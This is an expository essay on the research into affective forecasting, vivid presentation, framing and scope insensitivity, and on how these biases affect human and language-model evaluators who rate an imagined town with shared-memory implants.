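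Wilson and Gilbert treat this as an exception to the impact bias, because people who are calm tend to underestimate strong feelings rather than overestimate them. The same evaluator can therefore make both errors. For example, an evaluator who spends the day among friendly colleagues may overestimate how long residents would mind the embarrassment and underestimate how much a lonely resident would value the company.

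### Whether people misread the question

Levine and colleagues suspected that the usual procedure exaggerates the bias. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", then later ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. If people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the event, their prediction and their later report describe different feelings.

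To test this, the researchers surveyed students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it. The analysis covered 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. Students predicted almost exactly the same happiness whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about Obama's victory. When they later reported their general happiness, both sides had overestimated the effect of the result, by 0.48 for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's. When they reported their feelings about the victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

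The correlation between forecast and actual feeling was 0.89 for feelings about the victory and 0.30 for happiness in general. The first figure overstates how accurately people forecast their feelings, because it pools supporters of both candidates. People could predict much of the difference between being pleased and being upset just from knowing which candidate they supported.

In a separate study, 99 students answered the general question about a future election and then said how they had understood it. Between 75% and 81%, depending on the options offered, had taken it to be about the election. An experiment with exam grades showed that clarifying the question helps. One group of students answered the general question only after saying how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Another group answered the general question alone. Among students who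 did worse than they expected, the average gap between predicted and later happiness on a nine-point scale was 0.63 points in the first group and 1.94 points in the second.

These students were also right on average about how they would feel about a disappointing grade, predicting 4.34 and reporting 4.04. However, across everyone who answered this question, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute this partly to the vagueness of "lower than expected", which covered anything from a slight slip to a fail. If an outcome description leaves details open, evaluators may likewise be right on average even though few of them have pictured the outcome correctly.

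Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When researchers asked after a delay, the average overestimate was 0.80 for general feelings and 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they asked immediately after the event, it was 0.16 for general feelings and −0.01 for feelings about the event. Only the 0.80 overestimate differed reliably from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis had left out contrary studies, classified studies badly, combined conditions meant to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. When they corrected what they saw as errors, the overestimate for feelings about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 when feelings were measured after a delay, and from −0.01 to between 0.35 and 0.50 when they were measured immediately after the event. They also questioned the claim about misreading,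 because focalism may cause the misreading. People who expect an event to affect them strongly may focus on it and so read the question as being about it.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their coding in a rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. They showed that even with their critics' changes, the overestimate was still largest for general feelings after a delay. They also found that students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question. This counts against the focalism explanation, though importance is only a rough measure of focus.

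The rejoinder includes a new experiment on what counts as a delay. Participants who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article and reported 4.33 immediately, 3.41 after answering questions about how well written it was, and 2.93 after watching a neutral two-minute video. Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that people can predict the feeling itself. The results also show that a correct prediction of the first reaction quickly becomes a poor prediction of later feelings.

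The two sides disagree less about the town than about the literature. The town's description is set two years after the programme began, and an evaluator presumably wants to know how good the residents' lives are, including the hours when nobody is thinking about implants. Both sides accept that people overestimate in this case, although Levine and colleagues think a clearer question would remove much of the error. An evaluator could at least judge separately how residents would feel about the implant and how good their days would be.

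### Forecasts of ordinary days

Elections and exams are unusual events, but Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 people through an ordinary week. Participants predicted their feelings for the week at its start, and for the next day each evening. Nine times a day, their phones prompted them to rate how they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100, on feelings such as "relaxed", "excited", "sad" and "irritated". At the end of each day and of the week, they rated how they had felt over the whole period. The table gives the average forecast minus the average of each kind of rating.

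| Forecast | Gap from ratings in the moment | Gap from ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feeling tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 |
| Positive feeling next week | +3.3 | −2.2 |
| Negative feeling next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

The daily errors are small, and two of the gaps between forecasts and retrospective ratings (−0.2 and −2.2) are too small to distinguish from zero. But people expected a considerably worse week than they had, with negative feeling averaging about 40 in their forecasts and about 24 in their ratings in the moment. Because these are averages across people, overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, so individual forecasts must often have been further off.

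The measure used to check a forecast matters as much as the length of the forecast. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts may agree better with ratings made afterward than with ratings made at the time because people rely on memory for both forecasts and later ratings. If so, an evaluator's forecast and a resident's recollection could agree partly because they share the same error.

Participants also showed relative accuracy from one day to the next, which is closer to what a rater needs than the comparison between people. When someone predicted 10 points more negative feeling than usual for them, they felt about 2.5 points more than usual the next day. They were right about the direction but overestimated how much the next day would differ from a normal one, though noisy ratings would produce some of this pattern.

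In Moeck and colleagues' second study, 69 people predicted their feelings about specific events. Each morning for two weeks, they named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. On average they overestimated negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated positive ones by 0.15. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large as the overall error for negative feelings, while forecasts of sadness and disgust were accurate on average. Relative accuracy was better than in the first study. When people's forecasts were one point more negative than usual, their experiences were about half a point more negative on average.

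Most of these events were mild. The negative feelings people experienced averaged 1.71 on a scale that starts at 1, so there was little room for a large error. The second study is therefore good evidence that people can predict how they will feel about a tedious meeting, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for something that could change their lives.

The direction of the error also varies more than the term "impact bias" suggests. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, list recent studies in which people overestimated their feelings, underestimated them or got them about right. They also point out that researchers have mostly studied high-energy emotions such as excitement and anger, and rarely calm, contentment or fatigue. These quieter feelings might well matter most after two years in the town.

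### Whether errors grow with unfamiliarity

If people made the same error about familiar and unfamiliar outcomes, they could still rank them correctly. Suppose an evaluator compares the town's implants with a programme of weekly neighbourhood dinners, and that residents' average happiness would be 60 out of 100 with the dinners and 55 with the implants (these numbers are invented). An evaluator who overestimates both by 3 points still correctly prefers the dinners. One who overestimates the dinners by 3 points and the implants by 12 predicts 63 for the dinners and 67 for the implants, and so wrongly prefers the implants.

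There is little evidence about which of these is more realistic. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases with a novel virtual reality-based paradigm* (Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues, 2023) gave 30 people two-sentence descriptions of 45 scenes, such as a beach with turquoise water. Participants predicted how pleasant and how arousing each scene would be, and rated how often they came across something like it, from never to more than once a week. They then watched a 20-second film of each scene in a virtual-reality headset. Their forecasts were too extreme for pleasant and unpleasant scenes, and accurate on average for neutral ones.

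The more often people encountered a type of scene, the smaller their error about how arousing it would be. But the neutral scenes were also more common, so the pattern could arise just because people make smaller errors about dull things. When the researchers looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral scenes separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. It was moderate for the pleasant and unpleasant scenes and close to zero for the neutral ones. Each group had only 15 scenes, so the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship.

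The comparison also has a flaw that more participants would not fix. Participants predicted how they would feel if they experienced the scene, but then only watched a film of it. Meeting a spider is presumably more alarming than watching one in a headset, so some of the apparent overestimate could be an accurate forecast of how people would feel if they met one. If the difference in feeling between film and reality is larger for rare and dramatic scenes than for everyday ones, this alone could make errors seem to grow as scenes become less familiar.

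Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked people in a hospital's main hall to choose an event in their own lives that was almost certain to happen in four weeks. Some were buying a home, and others had to tell relatives about a bad diagnosis. The 295 people in the final analysis predicted how they would feel about the event on a scale from 1 to 10, then rated their actual feelings on the same scale by phone within eight hours of it. The predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.70. On average, people felt better than they had predicted about both bad events (6.51 instead of 5.72) and good ones (8.29 instead of 8.01). The study found no link between the error in people's predictions and how often they had been through the event before. Christophe and Hansenne also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found no effect of familiarity.

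This is better evidence than the pilot, but it is also inconclusive. Christophe and Hansenne counted overestimates as positive errors and underestimates as negative ones, so larger errors in both directions among inexperienced people could have cancelled out. People who have never bought a home also have related experience, such as signing contracts, moving house and hearing friends complain about mortgages. None of these studies includes an event as strange as the town, so an evaluator should not assume that people's errors about it would be as small as their errors about tomorrow.

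### Forecasting for other people

Nearly all of these experiments compare people's forecasts with their own later feelings, but an evaluator usually has to predict how others will feel. The Happier Lives Institute makes a similar move from people's own feelings to those of others. It suggests that flawed intuitions about happiness could lead people to overlook important global problems, and recommends comparing those problems by measuring happiness directly.

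Some of the same causes of error should affect predictions about other people's feelings. An evaluator who thinks only about the implant will neglect the rest of the residents' lives, as they would the rest of their own, and there is no obvious reason they would foresee other people's adaptation better. Projection is probably a larger problem, because the evaluator can project their temperament as well as a passing mood. An evaluator who hates gossip might correctly predict that they would be miserable in the town but be wrong about most of the people who live there.

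The government could reduce this last error by asking prospective residents for their own forecasts. In Moeck and colleagues' first study, people who predicted 10 points more negative feeling than others for the next day then felt about 8 points more, averaged over the days of the study. Much of this probably reflects stable differences in temperament, which people know about themselves and an evaluator doesn't. Prospective residents would have no special knowledge of what the implant is like, but their forecasts might still show who would need the most support.

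All this research concerns one of the evaluator's five steps, imagining what the outcome would be like. The experimenters usually tell participants which event to consider, so participants do not have to work out consequences themselves, such as that friends might stop confiding in one another. Levine and colleagues' findings also concern the last step, because someone can forecast a feeling correctly but answer a different question from the one asked.

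## What vivid presentation does to a judgment

The style of a description affects how an evaluator imagines the town. A writer could summarise the residents' mornings in a table or narrate one of them. Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally engaging a presentation or mental picture is. People disagree about whether more vividness improves judgments.

One view is that vividness supplies something a flat description leaves out. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Slovic argues that people who will go to extraordinary lengths to rescue one person in distress ignore genocide because of "psychic numbing", in which large numbers fail to produce feelings in proportion to the suffering. Brandt's advice to go over the facts vividly fits this view. The rival view is that vividness makes a description more influential without adding evidence. An evaluator who reads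 about one resident's tearful morning learns nothing about the other 3,999 residents, but may rate the town as if they were all equally unhappy.

### Separating style from information

Psychologists often follow Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in calling information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete, likely to provoke images, and close to the reader in time, space or the senses. This definition describes a text or a picture, and a vivid text doesn't guarantee a vivid image in the reader's mind. One evaluator might picture the town clearly after reading a table, while another pictures nothing after a page of good prose. According to *Beyond the obvious*, people who habitually form vivid images were often less swayed by vivid information than others, perhaps because they also picture the dull facts.

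Vivid accounts usually also contain more information. A resident's diary might mention that she sleeps badly, and an evaluator who then lowers their rating may be responding to the bad sleep rather than to the vivid style.

An experiment can isolate the effect of style by giving two randomly chosen groups the same facts in different forms. If the groups' ratings differ, style affected them. But the difference doesn't show which group judged better, so deciding between the rival views also requires a standard to check the ratings against. The true rate of infection could be the standard for a judgment about risk, but it is harder to find one for a judgment about value.

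### Whether vivid messages persuade

Most of the research measures whether a vivid message changes people's attitudes more than a plain one. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes that conclusion and describes two later experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, although it had not changed their attitudes any more. So asking evaluators whether the writing influenced them may not reveal whether it did.

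Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments, which had 7,575 participants in total. Vivid presentation had an effect size of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions to act, or 0.17 and 0.22 after they removed outliers. If evaluators' ratings of the town had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the effect on attitudes, 0.17 to 0.31, would move the average rating by between a quarter and half a point on the seven-point scale. That shift is probably smaller than the differences between evaluators, but averaging over more evaluators wouldn't remove it.

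These estimates may be too high. The meta-analysis left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages. The results were also skewed as they would be if researchers had left small experiments with disappointing results unpublished. Blondé and Girandola concluded that such bias was unlikely because their test for it was not significant, but the result was close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes).

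Many of the experiments changed the facts as well as the vividness. In some, one group read statistics and the other read a personal story. The effect on intentions was larger in experiments that used testimonials, though there were only five of these. It was smaller in experiments that compared abstract with concrete material, where the two groups presumably received more similar information.

Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In an experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993), people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version (an effect of −0.46). Frey and Eagly suggested that the colourful details distracted listeners from the argument. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* reports experiments supporting a different explanation, that the effect depends on the favourability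 of the information that comes to mind. A vivid account of the town might remind one evaluator of a grandmother's village where nobody locked their doors, and another of the secret police. It could raise the first evaluator's rating and lower the second's, and these changes would offset each other in the average.

The medium also seems to matter. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, by Shen, Sheer and Li, combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found that stories had a small effect overall (a correlation of 0.063). Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Evaluators usually read outcome descriptions, so this is some reassurance that vivid writing will not sway them much.

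Researchers can also ask people to imagine the outcome themselves. *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) analysed four decades of studies that prompted consumers to imagine, for example, life with a product. Across 40,705 respondents, imagining had a small positive effect on behaviour. An instruction to "imagine living in the town" could therefore shift a rating slightly, even though it adds no facts.

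### Identifiable victims

The best-known evidence that vividness distorts judgment is the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to help one specific person than to help many people described by statistics. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports an experiment in which 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each earned five dollars for completing a survey about technology. They then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version gave figures on food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. The other had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

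Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. These participants gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by reducing what they gave to Rokia. In another of the experiments, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

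As Small and colleagues point out, there is no correct amount to give, so the results show inconsistency but not which amount is mistaken. Someone who thinks flat descriptions leave out what matters can say that $2.83 was the informed response and that people gave $1.17 because they failed to grasp what hunger is like. Someone who distrusts vividness can argue that $1.17 was the informed response. The letters also differed in content. Rokia's letter promised that the money would go to her and change her life, while a reader of the other letter might reasonably have wondered what five dollars could do for 11 million hungry Ethiopians.

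An earlier experiment controlled the information much better. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to contribute towards a house for a needy family. Some people received a letter saying the charity had already selected the family, and others a letter saying it would select one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave more when the charity had already chosen. This is good evidence that people respond to whether a victim is a specific person, but weaker evidence about vividness, since neither letter gave donors anything to picture.

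Later research has cast doubt on the whole effect. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average effect size of only 0.10 for a single identified victim and roughly zero for identified groups. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the comparison between an identified victim and statistics and found no difference in donations. When they reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis to allow for unpublished results, the estimated effect was close to zero.

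Their participants gave imaginary money, which might have affected the result. But Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review from VU Amsterdam found the effect had also failed to hold up in field experiments. So it seems unwise to assume that naming one resident of the town would change ratings by anywhere near the difference found in the original experiment.

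Vivid presentation can strengthen people's feelings without increasing what they give. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024), people read an appeal to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Some versions included a photograph of a girl, or the photograph and a few lines about "Laura, 4 years old", whose parents could not afford presents. The extra material strengthened people's emotional reactions, but it did not increase the amount offered by a separate group who saw the same appeals. In another experiment, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer produced stronger feelings but smaller donations than a description of a hospital's work.

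These donations were also hypothetical, but they at least made people think about a cost. Rating the town involves no cost, so ratings may follow feelings more closely than donations do. None of these experiments tests this possibility, which is worth testing before concluding from the failed replications that vivid descriptions don't change ratings.

Developers who replace human evaluators with language models could reintroduce the problem. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave 16 models a hypothetical five-dollar budget and appeals modelled on the human experiments. On average, the models favoured the identified victim, with an effect size of 0.22, about twice the meta-analytic figure for people. Results ranged from a strong preference for the identified victim (1.56) to a strong preference for statistical victims (−0.85). Asking models to think step by step increased the effect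 from 0.15 to 0.41. Only an instruction to reason in utilitarian terms reliably removed it.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

An evaluator has to foresee what else will follow from an outcome as well as judge how good it is, and imagining an event can affect how likely it seems. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

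If how likely an outcome seems depends on how easy it is to imagine, trying and failing to imagine it should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985), using an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

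This is a particular problem for unfamiliar outcomes. An evaluator can easily picture a crowd outside the mayor's house after an embarrassing secret gets out, but would find it much harder to picture residents gradually losing track of which opinions were originally theirs. An evaluator who tries hard to imagine this second outcome may therefore conclude that it won't happen. Asking evaluators to imagine what could go wrong might thus make them less worried about the strangest risks.

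Imagination can also help people use evidence. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, from the MCAB Lab, describes research published in 2021 in which people imagined a scenario involving COVID-19, then estimated the risk of infection in their area and received the real figure. Participants learned more from a surprising figure if they had first imagined the scenario. Imagination helped them move towards the true answer, but it did so in combination with accurate figures, which nobody has for the town.

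### Why detailed scenarios are convincing

Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, because more things have to go as described, yet people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future in which both events happen is also one in which relations end.

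Suppose an AI system predicts that, if the town gets the implants, neighbours will take down their fences, eat together on Sundays, share childcare, lend one another money and look after anyone who falls ill. If each prediction is 80% likely and the five are independent, the chance that all of them come true is about 33%. An evaluator may still find the full story more convincing than any of its parts, because each detail makes the others easier to picture.

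Friendly neighbours probably do all five, so the details might not be independent, and the chance of the whole story could be as high as 80%. If that chance is 33%, and the evaluator would give the town a 6 if everything happened and an average of 3 otherwise, the expected rating is 0.33 × 6 + 0.67 × 3, or about 4. An evaluator who gets absorbed in the story and assumes it will all happen will give the town a 6.

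This only applies to details that are predictions. If the evaluator's task is to rate a town in which all five things have happened, it doesn't matter how probable they were, and the extra details just clarify which town is being rated. So an evaluator needs to know whether a description specifies an outcome or forecasts the result of a plan. The original description could be read either way, because the AI system attached it to a plan but wrote it in the present tense.

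### Mental images and moral judgment

Images may also affect which parts of an outcome seem to matter morally. In *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. People who did relatively better on a visual memory task than on a verbal one disapproved of the sacrifice more. In a second experiment, people disapproved of it less while doing a visual task, which would have interfered with forming images, but a verbal task did not have this effect. In a third, people reported picturing the person sacrificed more than the people saved.

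Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person for several, so these experiments can't settle whether imagery improved anyone's judgment. But the imbalance in what people pictured is a concern under any moral theory. An evaluator can easily picture a family packing a van because they refused the implant, but not a burglary that didn't happen or a fall in loneliness across 4,000 people. Harms concentrated on a few people may therefore get more attention than benefits spread over many.

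Another way to study the effect of mental images is to test people with aphantasia, who form few or none. Scimex's *Imagine your worst nightmare* describes an experiment that measured skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, while people read frightening stories. Skin conductance rose as the stories went on in most people but stayed almost flat in people with aphantasia. Both groups reacted equally to frightening photographs, so people with aphantasia were capable of fear, but the stories produced little of it.

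If outcome descriptions work like these stories, two conscientious evaluators, one with aphantasia and one without, could read the same text and differ greatly in how much they feel. The one with aphantasia wouldn't necessarily give a worse rating, since a skin response is not a judgment. They might even be less distracted by whichever part of the town is easiest to picture. But if feelings help people weigh privacy against company, as Slovic's view suggests, that evaluator could lack something useful. Comparing how people with and without aphantasia rate outcomes would be more informative than comparing their skin responses.

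### Two descriptions of the same town

Suppose two writers describe the town with shared memories using the same facts. The first writes:

> After two years, all 4,000 residents have the implant. Each morning, they remember what people in adjacent households experienced and felt the day before, as clearly as they remember their own experiences and emotions. The recall can be turned off at any time. Reported loneliness has fallen by 50% and burglary is close to zero. Ninety per cent of residents say they would not go back.

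The second writes:

> The programme began two years ago, and everyone in this town of 4,000 now has the implant. You wake up remembering yesterday. You remember the day the people next door had just as clearly, including how it felt, and they can remember yours. You can turn these memories off whenever you like. People report half as much loneliness as before, and burglary has almost disappeared. Nine in ten of your neighbours say they would not go back.

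The second version makes it harder to mistake the memories for pooled camera footage. It also spells out that the neighbours can remember the reader's day. This follows from the first version, because everybody has the implant, but an evaluator could easily miss it. Vividness makes a rating better informed when it helps the evaluator understand the facts or what they imply.

But the second version also asks the reader to imagine lying in one bed on one morning. This makes one person's privacy vivid, while loneliness and burglary remain statistics. The writer could skew it further by adding "you remember their quarrel" or "you remember the joke that made them laugh at dinner". Either detail would be true in some homes on some days, and the two would probably move ratings in opposite directions, though neither gives any information about how often neighbours quarrel or laugh.

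A developer could show evaluators the first version, then the second, and ask anyone who changes their rating which fact made the difference. An evaluator might drop from 5 to 3 because they hadn't realised that the neighbours could remember them, a fact already in the first version. If the rating dropped because of an added quarrel, the evaluator needs to know how common quarrels are before giving it that much weight.

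A harder case is the evaluator who understood everything the first time but now feels how exposed they would be. That feeling could be evidence of a real loss that a table of figures would never have conveyed. But it is also probably closer to how a resident feels on the first morning than to how they feel after nearly two years.

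## How wording, comparison and scale change a judgment

Two equally plain descriptions of the same outcome can also produce different ratings, which is called a framing effect. For example, an evaluator might give the town with shared memories a 5 after reading that loneliness has fallen by half, but a 4 after reading that half the earlier loneliness remains. At most one of those ratings can be right. Ratings also depend on what evaluators compare the town with, and on whether they notice how large its effects are.

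### The same outcome in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only the wording had changed, but just 22% of this group chose the certain option.

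Tversky and Kahneman argue that wording changes the reference point from which people judge gains and losses, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference point is that everybody dies, and saving x lives is worth √x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so the certain option looks better. If the reference point is instead that everybody lives, x deaths are worth −√x. The 400 certain deaths are then worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

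The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with over 6,000 participants and found an effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four attempts, all successful. But Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, did not replicate the effect. In autumn 2020, 1,000 Americans chose between two ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. The wording changed the share choosing the certain option by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that Gaines collected showed a clear effect. Gaines had also repeated the total of 600 in the version about saving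 lives, which made it easier to see that the options were equal on average.

One objection is that the two descriptions don't mean the same thing to readers. David Mandel suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. Preferring the certain option only in the first version would then be sensible. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the versions shrank from 32 percentage points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group this reduction could easily have been due to chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect.

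A broader version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that speakers choose their words for reasons, so listeners can learn from the choice. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. An evaluator who reads that half the loneliness remains might reasonably infer that the writer expected a larger reduction, and give a lower rating because of it. A developer could test this by telling evaluators that a coin toss determined the wording. If the ratings still differed, that inference could not justify the difference.

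The disease problem also differs from the evaluator's task because it involves choosing between a certainty and a gamble. A closer comparison is a 1988 experiment in which Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated the same minced beef more highly when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat. The difference was smaller among people who had tasted the beef. Evaluators have no direct experience of the town, so wording may affect them more than it affects people judging familiar things.

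### Attributes without a reference point

Evaluators can also neglect a fact because they don't know whether it is good or bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered about $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered about $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. The difference between $20 and $24 was not statistically significant on its own, but the reversal between seeing both and seeing one was.

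Hsee's explanation is that few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so someone who sees only one dictionary can't tell whether 10,000 is impressive, though everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries can compare the number of entries. According to the evaluability hypothesis, an attribute that people have no reference point for has less influence when they judge options separately and more when they compare them side by side.

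*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) tested the idea with an invented exam. The researchers asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score, and they varied what students knew about the exam.

| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
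|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

With no reference point, students rated the worst possible score almost as highly as the best. Students who knew the average could tell good scores from bad ones but not good from excellent. Only students who knew the range distinguished all four scores.

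Hsee and colleagues point out that an attribute can be hard to evaluate even if people understand it perfectly. A traveller knows what $50 is but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Yes-or-no attributes are usually easier to evaluate because people know both possible values and which is better.

Unfamiliar outcomes consist largely of attributes whose range evaluators don't know. Suppose residents of the town woke up remembering the days of people in two neighbouring homes, or in twenty. Evaluators who saw only one version might well give similar ratings, since nobody knows how many other people's days are a lot to remember. The same goes for how clear the memories are. Evaluators can more easily judge whether residents can switch the recall off, and they have some idea of what almost no burglary would mean. Their ratings may therefore depend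 on these familiar features, even if the number of homes makes more difference to residents' lives.

Comparing options side by side sometimes clearly improves judgment. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware valued it more than other people valued a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. The larger set is at least as good, since an owner can throw the broken pieces away. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar mistake with gambles. When students made two choices, 73% picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. They could have picked a pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750. When the researchers showed a different group the combined amounts for each pair, everyone chose the better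 pair.

But many reversals involve a real trade-off, and it isn't obvious that the side-by-side answer is better. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) raises this question using examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In one, people who see two candidates for Congress together prefer the one who would create 5,000 jobs but has a criminal conviction to the one who would create 1,000 and has a clean record. People who see one candidate at a time rate the one with the clean record higher. Someone who thinks honesty matters more than any plausible number of jobs could say that the comparison distracted voters from it.

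Comparison can also exaggerate small differences. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang point out that people compare options when choosing but usually experience only the one they chose. If loneliness fell by 50% in the town and by 47% in a second town, residents would probably never notice the difference, because they would live in only one of them. An evaluator who sees both figures might give the difference considerable weight.

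Raters in RLHF already compare two outputs, so they have some protection against the dictionary problem. However, each output becomes the reference point for the other, so whoever chooses the alternative influences which facts count. Being able to switch off the recall looks generous when an evaluator sees the town beside one with cameras in every home, but it looks like a poor substitute for privacy beside a town with weekly neighbourhood dinners.

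### Insensitivity to scale

In a study of scope insensitivity, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to put nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This was a contingent valuation survey, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a way to estimate how much people value a public good simply because it exists. The result was controversial partly because the US government was using such surveys to assess damages for oil spills.

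Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay by how the image makes them feel. The number of birds doesn't change the image. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) contrasts this valuation by feeling with valuation by calculation. In one experiment, people considered how much to donate to save either one panda or four. They offered considerably more for four when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for one or four when they saw appealing photographs. This complicates any attempt to make evaluators care about an outcome by making it vivid, because the stronger feeling may distract them from the outcome's size.

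Feeling is only one possible explanation. *When Is More Better?*, a review of how people value different amounts of something, adds that people are less sensitive to size when they have no reference point for the amount or see only one amount at a time. Both conditions applied in the bird study, since few people know how many birds die in oil ponds and each respondent saw one figure. People may also have been paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which need not cost more when the cause is bigger.

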